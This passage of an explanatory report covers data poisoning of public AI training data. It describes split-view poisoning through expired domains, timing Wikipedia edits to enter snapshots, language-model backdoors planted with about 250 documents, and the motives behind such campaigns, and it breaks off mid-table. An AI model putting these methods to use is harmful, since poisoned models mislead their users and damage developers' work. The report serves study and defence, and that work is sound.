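# Individuals who poison public AI training data for ideological or financial reasons

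## Who contributes to public training data, and why some sabotage it

AI models learn to write, answer questions and make pictures by training on large collections of text and images, most of which developers gather from the public web. Almost anyone can add to that material by posting on a forum, editing Wikipedia, sharing code or rating a chatbot's answers. Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a model's training data to change or damage the model. Security researchers have studied it for more than a decade; *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of threats to AI models, cites experiments from 2012. States and companies can poison data, but so can private individuals, who need little more than an internet connection and whose motives include protest and profit.

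Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, planted false text of this kind in early 2024. She invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and blamed it on blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists share studies before peer review. The fictional lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all describing bixonimania as a real condition. Osmanovic Thunström wanted a teaching example because, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, few of her students understood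 where a language model's information comes from.

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through the model's training or through a web search the chatbot runs when someone asks a question. The training route is much slower.

### From forum post to model

Companies that sell AI models rarely publish full details of their training data (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes them for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in enough detail to follow one forum post from the page to the model, though commercial developers may handle some steps differently.

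Before a post on an open forum can become training data, a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, has to find it. Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a non-profit has been building since 2007. Its crawler runs almost without human direction and gives priority to sites that many other sites link to, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), so a post on a busy forum has better odds of being copied than one on a new blog. The archive leans heavily towards English, and it lacks most or all pages from sites that block the crawler, such as Facebook and the New York Times. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised pages. If careful publishers withdraw, people who still post openly will contribute a larger share of the data.

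Common Crawl deliberately leaves its archive uncurated. People who build a dataset from it select pages and turn them into training data through a series of steps called a curation pipeline. For Olmo 3, the pipeline began with 252.6 billion documents, the newest from the end of 2024. Software extracted the readable text from each page. Simple rules then removed pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language detector kept only pages with English text. Together these filters, none of which checks whether a text is true, cut the collection to 38.8 billion documents.

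Ettinger and colleagues next removed copies. The crawler revisits the same sites and sites copy one another, so 67 percent of the remaining documents were exact duplicates. After removing those, they removed near-duplicates, such as one article under two different page headers, and then long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents. This step limits the effect of posting the same page many times, since a thousand identical pages are reduced to one.

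A classifier, a small program trained on samples of good and poor text, then gave every page a quality score, and another sorted the pages into 24 topics. The scores determined how often a page would appear in training. In Ettinger and colleagues' example, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times each. A step meant to clean the data can therefore make a false but well-written post appear more often in training.

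About 3.15 billion web documents contributed text to the final mix, roughly one for every eighty that Common Crawl supplied. That ratio is only a crude guide to a planted text's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the final dataset, because many of the documents removed were duplicates or in other languages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole route for website comments and estimated an inclusion probability of about 0.13 percent for a comment aimed at a random web page.

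The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Olmo 3's largest pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens of more selective material, and forum posts could enter a second time there. Ettinger and colleagues used another AI model to rewrite Reddit posts and their comments, from forums on academic subjects, as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9 percent of the midtraining mix. If a false answer survived the rewriting, the model would be trained on it as the correct answer to a question.

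Post-training, the last stage, uses chosen examples and ratings to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It depends on a different group of contributors. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists the sources of its 2.1 million example conversations. Of these, 302,406, or roughly one in seven, came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between the public and a free chatbot. Another 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, a project whose volunteers wrote and rated conversations.

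### Who can write to each source

The sources vary widely in how open they are and how much of the training data they supply. The last column shows each source's place in Olmo 3.

| Source | Who can add to it | Place in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in Common Crawl | Anyone with a website, or with an account on a site that accepts posts | 76.1% of pretraining tokens |
| Academic papers in PDF form | Anyone whose paper an academic site or preprint server will host | 13.6% of pretraining tokens |
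| Code on GitHub | Anyone with an account, in their own projects | 6.9% of pretraining tokens |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Almost any reader, though other editors can undo the change | 0.04% of pretraining tokens |
| Lists of image links | Whoever controls the web address behind a link | None, since Olmo 3 handles only text |
| Conversations and ratings | Volunteers, paid workers and users of free chatbots | Part of post-training |
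| Uploaded datasets | Anyone with an account on a site that hosts datasets | Parts of midtraining, post-training and the quality filter |

Large image collections often contain web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves. A developer who uses such a collection downloads whatever is at each address that day, which may differ from what the collection's makers saw.

A source's share of the tokens sometimes understates its influence. Wikipedia makes up a tiny share of pretraining data, but Ettinger and colleagues also had a model write reading-comprehension questions from Wikipedia passages, and those questions made up 3 percent of the midtraining data. The timing of an edit also matters, because their copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023 and later edits could not affect that part of the data.

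Uploaded datasets can also have a less obvious influence, by helping to determine how other people's writing is rated. The quality classifier that scored 9.7 billion web pages learned to recognize good text from four public collections, including WildChat and OpenHermes-2.5, the latter from a developer who publishes under the name Teknium. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with either dataset.

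### Poisoning a model and misleading a search

Poisoners have three main aims. The least targeted is to make a model worse at everything or at some broad task. The 2026 survey describes label flipping as a long-standing method. An attacker mislabels training examples, such as by labeling pictures of cats "dog", and the model learns the mistake.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a sentence, a style of writing or a faint pattern in an image. Without the trigger, the model performs as well as before, so ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor.

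Belief manipulation makes a model favour some claim, brand or view in everyday use, without needing a trigger. Graf and colleagues wrote short texts that praised Citroën over Renault, mixed them into the training data of small models, and found that the models came to favour Citroën. The aims can overlap. Graf and colleagues also describe poison that works like a backdoor but is meant to degrade the model, making it answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up.

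The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, which is different from the number of poisoned documents. A thousand poisoned documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 3.87 billion documents would give a poison rate of about one in four million. If a model's behaviour depended on the poison rate, one person could hardly affect a large model, because the amount of poison required would grow with the dataset. A larger dataset would offer little protection if the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned documents instead.

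Search-time manipulation changes an AI system's answers without changing the trained model. Many chatbots and search engines now look for web pages that match a question, paste the text into the model's input and have the model write an answer from it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who plants a page that the search finds can change the answer. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, gives the example of Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a cat who wears a top hat, speaks Cantonese and likes sweets. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, still presented these details as facts in February 2026. DuckDuckGo's AI summary once included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a hoax that AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) links to a Reddit group.

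Bixonimania looks more like these two cases than like poisoning. The team planted its texts in early 2024, and the chatbots repeated them by April. When Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, its newest pages from Common Crawl were about a year old, though a smaller crawl of scientific, educational and general sites, used in midtraining, had ended in June 2025. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and Osmanovic Thunström pointed out that chatbots draw on live information from the internet. She described no test with web search switched off, which could have settled whether the chatbots found the texts online or learned them in training. Her experiment is good evidence that planted text can reach a chatbot's users, but only weakly supports the claim that the text changed a model.

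A search engine can stop showing a bad page within hours, but the effects of poisoned pretraining data stay in the model. Graf and colleagues warn that removing them may require retraining the model from scratch.

### Why people do it

The most openly declared motive is opposition to AI itself. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the founding statement of Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted data to AI crawlers: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." People with this aim can target any model, and they count any loss of quality as success. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the wider movement hopes that the public will find AI too unreliable to trust. These campaigns need publicity to attract recruits, but the engineers who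 build the filters read the same announcements. Protesters therefore have reason to advertise the campaign while hiding the individual files, and to keep supplying new ones, since each new model may use newer data and better filters.

Supporters see data poisoning as part of an old tradition of protest. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), an article by Claire Tanner and colleagues at Monash University in Australia, compares it with the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's arrest and with hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. The sugar bowls are the closer match because poisoning works only while the people who clean the data overlook it, whereas a boycott has to be visible. Wilkowski thinks tricking a model is fairly easy but hard to count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content.

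Other people want only to protect their own work. Sadeddine and colleagues write that AI companies charge for products built on material from writers, publishers and Wikipedia contributors, who are not paid except through a few licensing deals. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth an estimated $250 million over five years. A blog owner cannot expect a similar deal, but can post a notice asking crawlers to stay away, and the European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to respect an opt-out from text and data mining. However, developers seldom share full details of their training data, so the owner can hardly check whether they complied. Some artists therefore alter what they publish. A startup called Poison Pill adds inaudible noise to songs that is meant to confuse a model in training, and MusicRadar's *With this poisoned music out there* reports that the company hopes to force AI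 firms to negotiate licences. Communications of the ACM presents Nightshade, a similar tool for images, as a way to discourage companies that scrape pictures despite opt-out lists.

This motive predicts an unusual mix of openness and secrecy, because AI companies must know that some songs are poisoned to be deterred, but must not be able to tell which ones. The only target is whoever takes the work without permission. The poisoning succeeds if a company leaves the work alone, even if no model is ever damaged.

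Unlike someone who wants to damage a model, someone who wants to persuade its users needs it to keep working well, because people won't take advice from a chatbot that talks nonsense. Graf and colleagues describe attackers who use a future model as a channel to its users, and their test texts included claims that Pfizer's vaccine is better than Moderna's. A campaigner with strong views on vaccines could sincerely write similar claims. A persuader's claim has to circulate widely while the plan behind it stays hidden. Persuaders should also care more than anyone about whether the effect lasts, because an opinion in the trained model reaches people who never see the original page.

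People who manipulate AI systems for profit have at least as much reason to be discreet. The respectable form of this trade is answer-engine optimisation (also called generative engine optimisation), which means writing or planting web content so that AI systems recommend a product. Karin Du Chenne of the market research company Kantar told AdNews that Reddit has an above-average impact in this field because it is a community where people talk to one another. That gives sellers an obvious reason to pose as satisfied customers. The pose fails once anyone notices it, so sellers should be the most discreet of all and choose the most specific targets, such as one kind of question about one product. They also have less reason to wait for a new model, because a planted page that turns up in searches can bring in buyers the same week. This suggests that sellers will mostly prefer search-time manipulation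 to poisoning.

Pranksters and demonstrators need people to discover the deception. They usually need to succeed only once, and they don't want the falsehood to last. In her papers on bixonimania, an invented condition, Osmanovic Thunström thanked a colleague on the Starship Enterprise and credited funding to the Lord of the Rings. Her team also consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit the harm. The falsehood may last anyway, because other researchers cited the papers and a peer-reviewed journal article called bixonimania an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real.

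People often have several of these motives at once. A member of a Reddit group who makes up a death from rabies may dislike AI and also enjoy the joke.

### States, companies and accidents

The Pravda network, a state-aligned campaign with a budget for mass publication, republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages across a large group of websites. Some public bodies poison data to protect people. In *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, the Australian Federal Police announced a tool that subtly alters images to make it harder for criminals to use them to produce abuse material or deepfakes.

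Graf and colleagues point out that private contributors have almost no direct control over any stage of the route into training data, because site owners decide who may post, crawler operators decide what to copy, and model developers decide what to keep. A company can run its own websites for years, pay staff to write for them, or license its text directly to a developer, while individuals post through the same forms as everyone else. One person with the right software can still run many accounts and post a great deal, so the number of accounts behind a campaign is weak evidence of how many people are involved.

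Paid posters are hard to classify as either individuals or companies. When a firm pays people to praise its product on forums, they post from private accounts, but the firm supplies the money and the message. To a forum moderator, each account looks as ordinary as a lone poster's, and stopping one poster achieves little if the firm can hire another. Poison Pill is also hard to classify, because a company makes the tool but each musician decides whether to use it.

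Honest mistakes and junk can do as much harm as deliberate poisoning. The scientists who cited bixonimania had apparently not read the papers and did not mean to mislead anyone, but their citations gave the invention its most credible support. Machine-written filler is a larger source of bad material. 404 Media's *AI generated boring history videos are flooding YouTube* describes AI-made history videos, most of them more than three hours long, that crowd out the work of real historians. The people who post such material want viewers, and any effect on a future model is incidental, though it could be serious. The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* reports lasting losses in reasoning in four small models after researchers continued their training on trivial Twitter posts. Sincere writing can also affect models. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that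 ordinary discussion of AI misbehaviour in the training data makes models more likely to misbehave.

Intent separates poison from all of this, and a dataset contains no record of intent. A false sentence about an eye disease looks the same whether its author was lying, joking or mistaken. Outsiders learn of a deliberate attempt mainly when the people behind it announce it, as Osmanovic Thunström and the founders of Poison Fountain did, or are careless enough to be traced. The known cases therefore lean towards protesters, artists and pranksters, who want attention, and probably undercount people trying to sell something or change opinions, because exposure would hurt their efforts.

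## How one person can reach a dataset through expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Graf and colleagues' estimate for website comments suggests that planted text seldom reaches a training dataset. Most researchers who study data poisoning assume that an attacker can already alter the data, and then measure the damage or look for ways to detect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways that an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get chosen material into a dataset without guessing which pages its makers would collect. One uses abandoned web addresses, and the other uses the regular copies that Wikipedia's operators make of the encyclopedia.

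### Renting the address behind a picture

LAION-400M, a public dataset released in 2021 for training image models, is a list of about 400 million web links, each with a caption. Its makers did not include the pictures because storing that many is expensive and republishing other people's work raises copyright and privacy problems. People who use the dataset may download the pictures from those links years later.

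People rent domain names, the addresses of websites, for a limited time. If the owner of a small photography site stops paying, the name lapses and anyone can take it over. The dataset's list of image links and captions still directs downloaders to that address, where the new owner can put any picture under the old file names. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because people who download the dataset later get different pictures from the ones its compilers saw. The new owner cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the list, or add links to it.

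Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, seven of captioned images and three of celebrity faces. In August 2022, 0.71 percent of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of that dataset, or about 40,000 images, for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05 percent, or about 200,000 images.

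Older datasets generally have more of their images on expired domains. PubFig, a 2010 collection of face images, had 6.48 percent of its images on such domains. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, a buyer with $1,000 could have taken control of 0.1 percent of its images. The list had taken almost a year to compile, long enough for some of the earliest sites to disappear.

A lapsed domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To find out whether they do, the team rented six domains from each of the ten datasets and began logging requests in August 2022. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers and web users. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's images on the rented domains and those images made up at least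 half of its requests. By this strict count, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month and CC3M, a 2018 collection of 3.3 million captioned images, at least 29 times a month.

Over six months, the team could have supplied altered pictures to more than 800 downloads. Instead, it answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error. In his talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini told anyone who had recently downloaded one of the datasets, "you have trusted me not to poison you."

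### What a thousand replaced pictures did

To test whether such an attack would change a model, Carlini and colleagues altered a private copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. A real attacker could not rewrite the captions, so the team searched for ones that already contained a useful word. For example, to make the model identify an unrelated photo as an apple, they would choose 1,000 pictures that had "apple" in their captions and were hosted on domains for sale, then replace each picture with that photo. The photo would then appear with the word 1,000 times during training.

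The team tried this with ten target labels at once, choosing domains that would have cost no more than $1,000 in total, and it worked for 60 percent of the labels. A similar test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The researchers paired 1,000 captions that LAION's records marked as unsafe with a harmless picture. The filter then flagged that picture as unsafe in about 90 percent of ten attempts.

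Each target required poisoning only 0.00025 percent of the dataset, or about one image in 400,000. In later experiments on language models, a similarly small number of documents, 250, was enough to plant a backdoor. So few images may be enough because almost nothing else in the dataset contradicts them. The dataset contains many photos of real apples, but no other captions for this particular photo.

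Carlini and colleagues showed only that they could make a model misjudge pictures they had picked in advance and placed in its training data. They did not show that the model became worse at recognising apples, or at anything else. The success rates are also rough because they come from ten targets and a single trained model. The experiment is good evidence that one person could have made a filter block a particular logo or portrait, but it is little evidence that $60 could ruin an image model.

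### A search for real attacks

This method had been available for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They had the original files for CC3M and found one such domain in that dataset. A speculator had bought it and served an advertisement in place of every image. Anyone who downloaded CC3M from then on received advertisements paired with the old captions, which amounts to a small accidental poisoning.

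LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files, only numerical summaries of them. The team compared those summaries and estimated that 183 million of the dataset's images, on 4.2 million domains, had changed in some way by August 2022. They examined a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

This search covered two datasets and stopped in 2022. It looked for changes of ownership, so it could have missed an original owner who deliberately swapped a website's pictures. Still, it is some evidence that expired domains were not a popular way to poison models. In his talk, Carlini contrasted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning with the near absence of real attacks. Part of the reason may be that a buyer has to pay for the domains up front, can't choose who downloads the pictures, and may never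 learn whether any model changed.

### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Almost anyone can add false text to Wikipedia for free, but keeping it there is difficult. Carlini and colleagues studied edits to the English edition from January 2021 to June 2022. When volunteers or their software reversed an edit, they did so within five minutes about half the time, but roughly a third of reversals took more than an hour.

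AI developers normally download a snapshot of Wikipedia, because its rules forbid crawling the live site. A snapshot is a copy of every article, published at regular intervals by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia. If an article is copied between a false edit and its removal, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently, even if it was on the website for only ten minutes. Frontrunning means timing an edit to fall just before the article is copied.

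An attacker can time an edit to enter a Wikipedia snapshot because the snapshots follow a predictable routine. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot process would reach an article. From this margin of error and data on how long bad edits last, they estimated that well-timed edits could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. A single attempt on a random article therefore has about a one in fifteen chance of success. Those odds are fifty times better than for a website comment, although only Graf and colleagues' figure for comments accounts for later filtering.

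Nobody could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way, because an attempt on hundreds of thousands of articles would run into bans and limits on editing speed. The estimate may be too low for a single article, though, because it assumes that the attacker tries only once. The team made no edits, out of concern for Wikipedia's volunteers. They also trained no model on an altered snapshot, so this part of the study, unlike the picture experiment, measured only how exposed the data was.

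The effect of a poisoned snapshot would also depend on how much of a model's training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 Google language model, but only 1.5 percent of the Pile, a later open dataset. Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's pretraining data is smaller still. A false sentence on English Wikipedia is now mixed with far more text from other sources, although developers may use the same article again in later training, as Olmo 3's did.

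### Contributors whose edits lasted

An editor whose false claims survive review does not need to time the edits, because every snapshot will include the claims until someone removes them. Several people have kept false or slanted text on Wikipedia for years. They wrote for human readers, and there is no sign that they were thinking about AI models, so "data poisoning" describes their work only loosely. But a developer who downloads a snapshot gets their text too.

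The Croatian edition had the most serious case. A group of its administrators, volunteers with the power to block other editors, effectively controlled the site from 2011 to 2020. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* summarises an outside expert's report for the Wikimedia Foundation, which found that the group seemed to be "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies." Articles under their control claimed that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans, and described a Second World War concentration camp as a labour camp. The group often cited dubious websites for such claims.

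The leading administrator, who used the name Kubura, ran about eighty sockpuppets (false accounts that made one person look like many) to manipulate discussions and elections on the site, while the group blocked editors who objected. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, the Signpost, traces complaints from other editors back to about 2007. In 2013 the Croatian press covered the story, and the country's education minister told pupils to use other sources. The group kept control until November 2020, when a discussion among volunteers from across Wikipedia ended in a global ban on Kubura. Snapshots of the Croatian edition carried no warning about the problem, even though it had been public for years before the ban.

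Most of Croatian Wikipedia was probably unaffected. In 2011, early in the group's period of control, expert reviewers compared 250 of its articles with their counterparts in the Croatian national encyclopedia. They judged 91 percent of the Wikipedia articles and 98 percent of the national encyclopedia's to be neutral. The worst distortions were in history and politics.

During the same decade, Google trained a multilingual version of BERT entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias, which almost certainly included the Croatian one. No one has shown that this or any other model produced a false account of the war because of the administrators' articles. To show this, a researcher would have to separate Wikipedia's effect from that of Croatian websites making the same claims, for example by training two models on data that differs only in which version of the articles it includes.

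Between 2012 and 2022, a woman writing as Zhemao invented large parts of medieval Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia. She wrote more than 200 connected articles, which described a silver mine at Kashin, a real town that never had one, and three Tatar uprisings that never happened. The article on the uprisings was almost as long as a novel. She posed as a historian with a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four sockpuppets to support her edits. A veteran editor gave her an award for her work. Editors also chose her article on Soviet deportations of Chinese people as a featured article and translated it into English, Arabic and Russian.

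Zhemao had no political cause and nothing to sell. She couldn't read her Russian sources properly, so she filled the gaps in machine translations from her imagination, then had to invent more to support what she had already written. She later said she created the sockpuppets because she was lonely. The hoax worked because editors checked that an article had sources and was not plagiarised, but seldom checked whether an obscure book in another language supported it. A Chinese novelist, Yifan, exposed her in June 2022 after noticing that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects were much shorter or missing.

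The size of Zhemao's project could make it more effective in a training dataset than an ordinary hoax. Her articles repeated the same inventions in different words, with different details and apparent sources, so software that removes duplicates would probably have kept them. The training data could then contain many seemingly separate accounts of one false event. This is a prediction, since no one has shown that her articles changed any model's output about Russian history.

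Paid editors usually make smaller changes. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had used middlemen to alter clients' pages without disclosing it, which breaks Wikipedia's rules. The clients included the state of Qatar. A former PR employee quoted in the article recalled that "the question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." According to Briefly's press digest *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, the alleged edits ran from 2016 to 2024, and a small consultancy made many of the earlier ones. The money came from governments and large organisations, but the work needed only a few people with Wikipedia accounts.

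The Bureau also investigated the Wikipedia page about AGRA, a farming initiative in Africa backed by the Gates Foundation. The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026) reports that Wikipedia's editors restored the page after the Bureau published its findings. If the changes date from 2024 or earlier, they remained on the page for at least a year. Missing criticism is harder for volunteers, and for anyone who later checks a dataset, to spot than a false statement.

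The Bureau said its investigation had shown how difficult it is to get away with paid edits. It made this point in its newsletter *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, after Elon Musk endorsed a post that cited its work as proof that Wikipedia was corrupt. The case of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, fits this view. The Signpost (2026) reports that people were paid to work on his article and that he complained in a message about a "10k fee per month". Other editors later undid the changes.

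These findings are compatible if Wikipedia's volunteers catch crude edits and miss mild ones. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, makes this argument in the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026). He thinks small changes work "precisely because they are hardly noticeable", and are hard to undo once other people have repeated them. No one has shown that a paid Wikipedia edit changed a trained model. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat such an edit the same day, but that would be search-time manipulation.

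### Why small editions are more exposed

Wikipedia relies on editors who disagree to check one another's work, and small editions have few editors. In 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month to Croatian Wikipedia. Smallbones explains that the Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions began separating from a common Serbo-Croatian edition in 2003, though speakers of each language can understand the others. Many editors then sorted themselves by political outlook, so the Croatian edition lost the people most likely to object to a nationalist account of the war.

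The report on Croatian Wikipedia, according to Cyber Security News, warned that a group that took over a whole edition might be able to change its content without raising much alarm elsewhere. Outsiders who might step in often can't read the language. On the English edition, the same group would have to contest articles one at a time with thousands of other editors.

Small Wikipedia editions are also easier to frontrun. Carlini and colleagues repeated their analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more exposed than English. They estimated that an attacker could reach between 0.95 and 25.3 percent of articles, depending on the edition, with a median of 8.2 percent. Copying a small edition takes less time, and that time varies less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict more accurately when an article will be copied. The Danish, Italian and Spanish editions were exceptions,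 with results close to those for English.

Multilingual datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, because developers have less text to choose from in most other languages. A false article in a small Wikipedia edition is therefore likely to make up a larger share of a model's training data in that language. It is also likely to face less scrutiny on the site.

A page with few readers on English Wikipedia may get no more checking than a page in a small edition. In May 2005 an anonymous user in Australia, who was active for eleven minutes, added two unsourced sentences about a supposed Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, probably a respelling of the name Jared Owens. Few people had a reason to read the article, and it stayed up for almost ten years.

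### Hashes for image links

A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel of a picture does, offers a simple technical defense against split-view poisoning. The makers of a dataset can calculate the hash when they collect a picture and publish it beside the link. A downloader then recalculates the hash and discards any picture that does not match. When Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the ten datasets, most of those who lacked hashes added them.

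| Dataset | Hashes of the image files |
|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Already had them, but most download tools ignored them |
| CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B | Added after the researchers' warning |
| COYO-700M | Only a looser kind of hash that an attacker can fool |
| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | None, although all three came out after the first version of the study |

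The team also added an option to check images against their original hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check remains optional because it would also reject many harmless images. CC3M originally listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so enforcing the check would discard more than 60 percent of the available images. Website owners had resized, cropped or recompressed many of the images that no longer matched, and a hash cannot distinguish such changes from an attack.

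When Carlini and colleagues submitted the paper to a security conference, reviewers objected that the attack worked only where standard protections were missing. The authors replied that those protections were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. They also explained why the makers of LAION-400M had left the check optional: "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one." Developers who use the check are certain to lose data, while the attack it prevents has never been seen in the wild, so most probably leave it off.

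Hashes also can't detect a picture that was already harmful when the dataset's makers collected it, because they show only that a file has not changed since then. Common Crawl has a similar limitation. Everyone who downloads a given release gets the same text, so an attacker can't swap it after collection, but there is no trusted earlier version of each page to compare with the archived one. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a caption only if the same picture appears with it on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but the rule would also discard pictures that appear only once.

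### Delayed snapshots and trusted editors

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots to prevent frontrunning. One was for the Wikimedia Foundation to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to act. They estimated that random copying spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5 percent of articles, because volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to reverse a bad edit. An attacker who kept restoring the edit from new accounts would weaken the protection.

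The other proposal is for the Foundation to copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime before publishing it. Volunteers make half of their reversals within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth. Only trusted editors' corrections would count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete true statements.

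Both estimates are based on edits that volunteers eventually reversed, so they leave out any that volunteers never noticed. A one-day delay would have made no difference to Zhemao's articles, which lasted up to ten years, or to a paid edit that stayed until journalists found it. It might have made the Croatian case worse, because the trusted editors there would have been the administrators themselves, and the final snapshot would have included their removal of other people's corrections.

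Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published, but it is unclear whether the Foundation had changed its snapshots by 2026. It is also unclear how many people who download image datasets use the hash check. Commercial developers disclose so little about their data that outsiders can't tell how exposed their models are.

Protecting a Wikipedia language edition from capture depends more on who runs it than on when anyone copies it. The 2021 report recommended that Croatian Wikipedia choose its administrators jointly with the other Serbo-Croatian communities and consider merging with them again, which would bring back editors who disagree. Smallbones found that volunteers were already rewriting articles and that some who had left in frustration were returning. But the report warned that the banned administrators could come back under new names and try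 to take control again.

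## How many poisoned documents it takes to change a model

Poisoned text that gets into a dataset may still be too scarce to affect a model. Carlini and colleagues had to replace 1,000 pictures to make an image model misjudge one chosen photo. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and researchers had generally assumed that a poisoner would need to control a fixed percentage of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in both large and small models.

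### The 250-document experiment

The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They normally trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

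The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. A website owner might want this so that a chatbot that retrieved a page containing the trigger couldn't produce anything useful from it. For the two smaller model sizes, the researchers also tried half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination to allow for chance.

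The team gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and calculated the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote next. At a perplexity of 50, each token is, on average, about as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 equally likely options. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to degrade the writing noticeably.

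The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the increase at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the largest. The backdoor was therefore weakest in the smallest model, where poisoned documents made up the largest share of the training data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally.

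The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data this was. The last column gives the number of documents it would have taken to match the smallest model's poison rate.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant poison rate |
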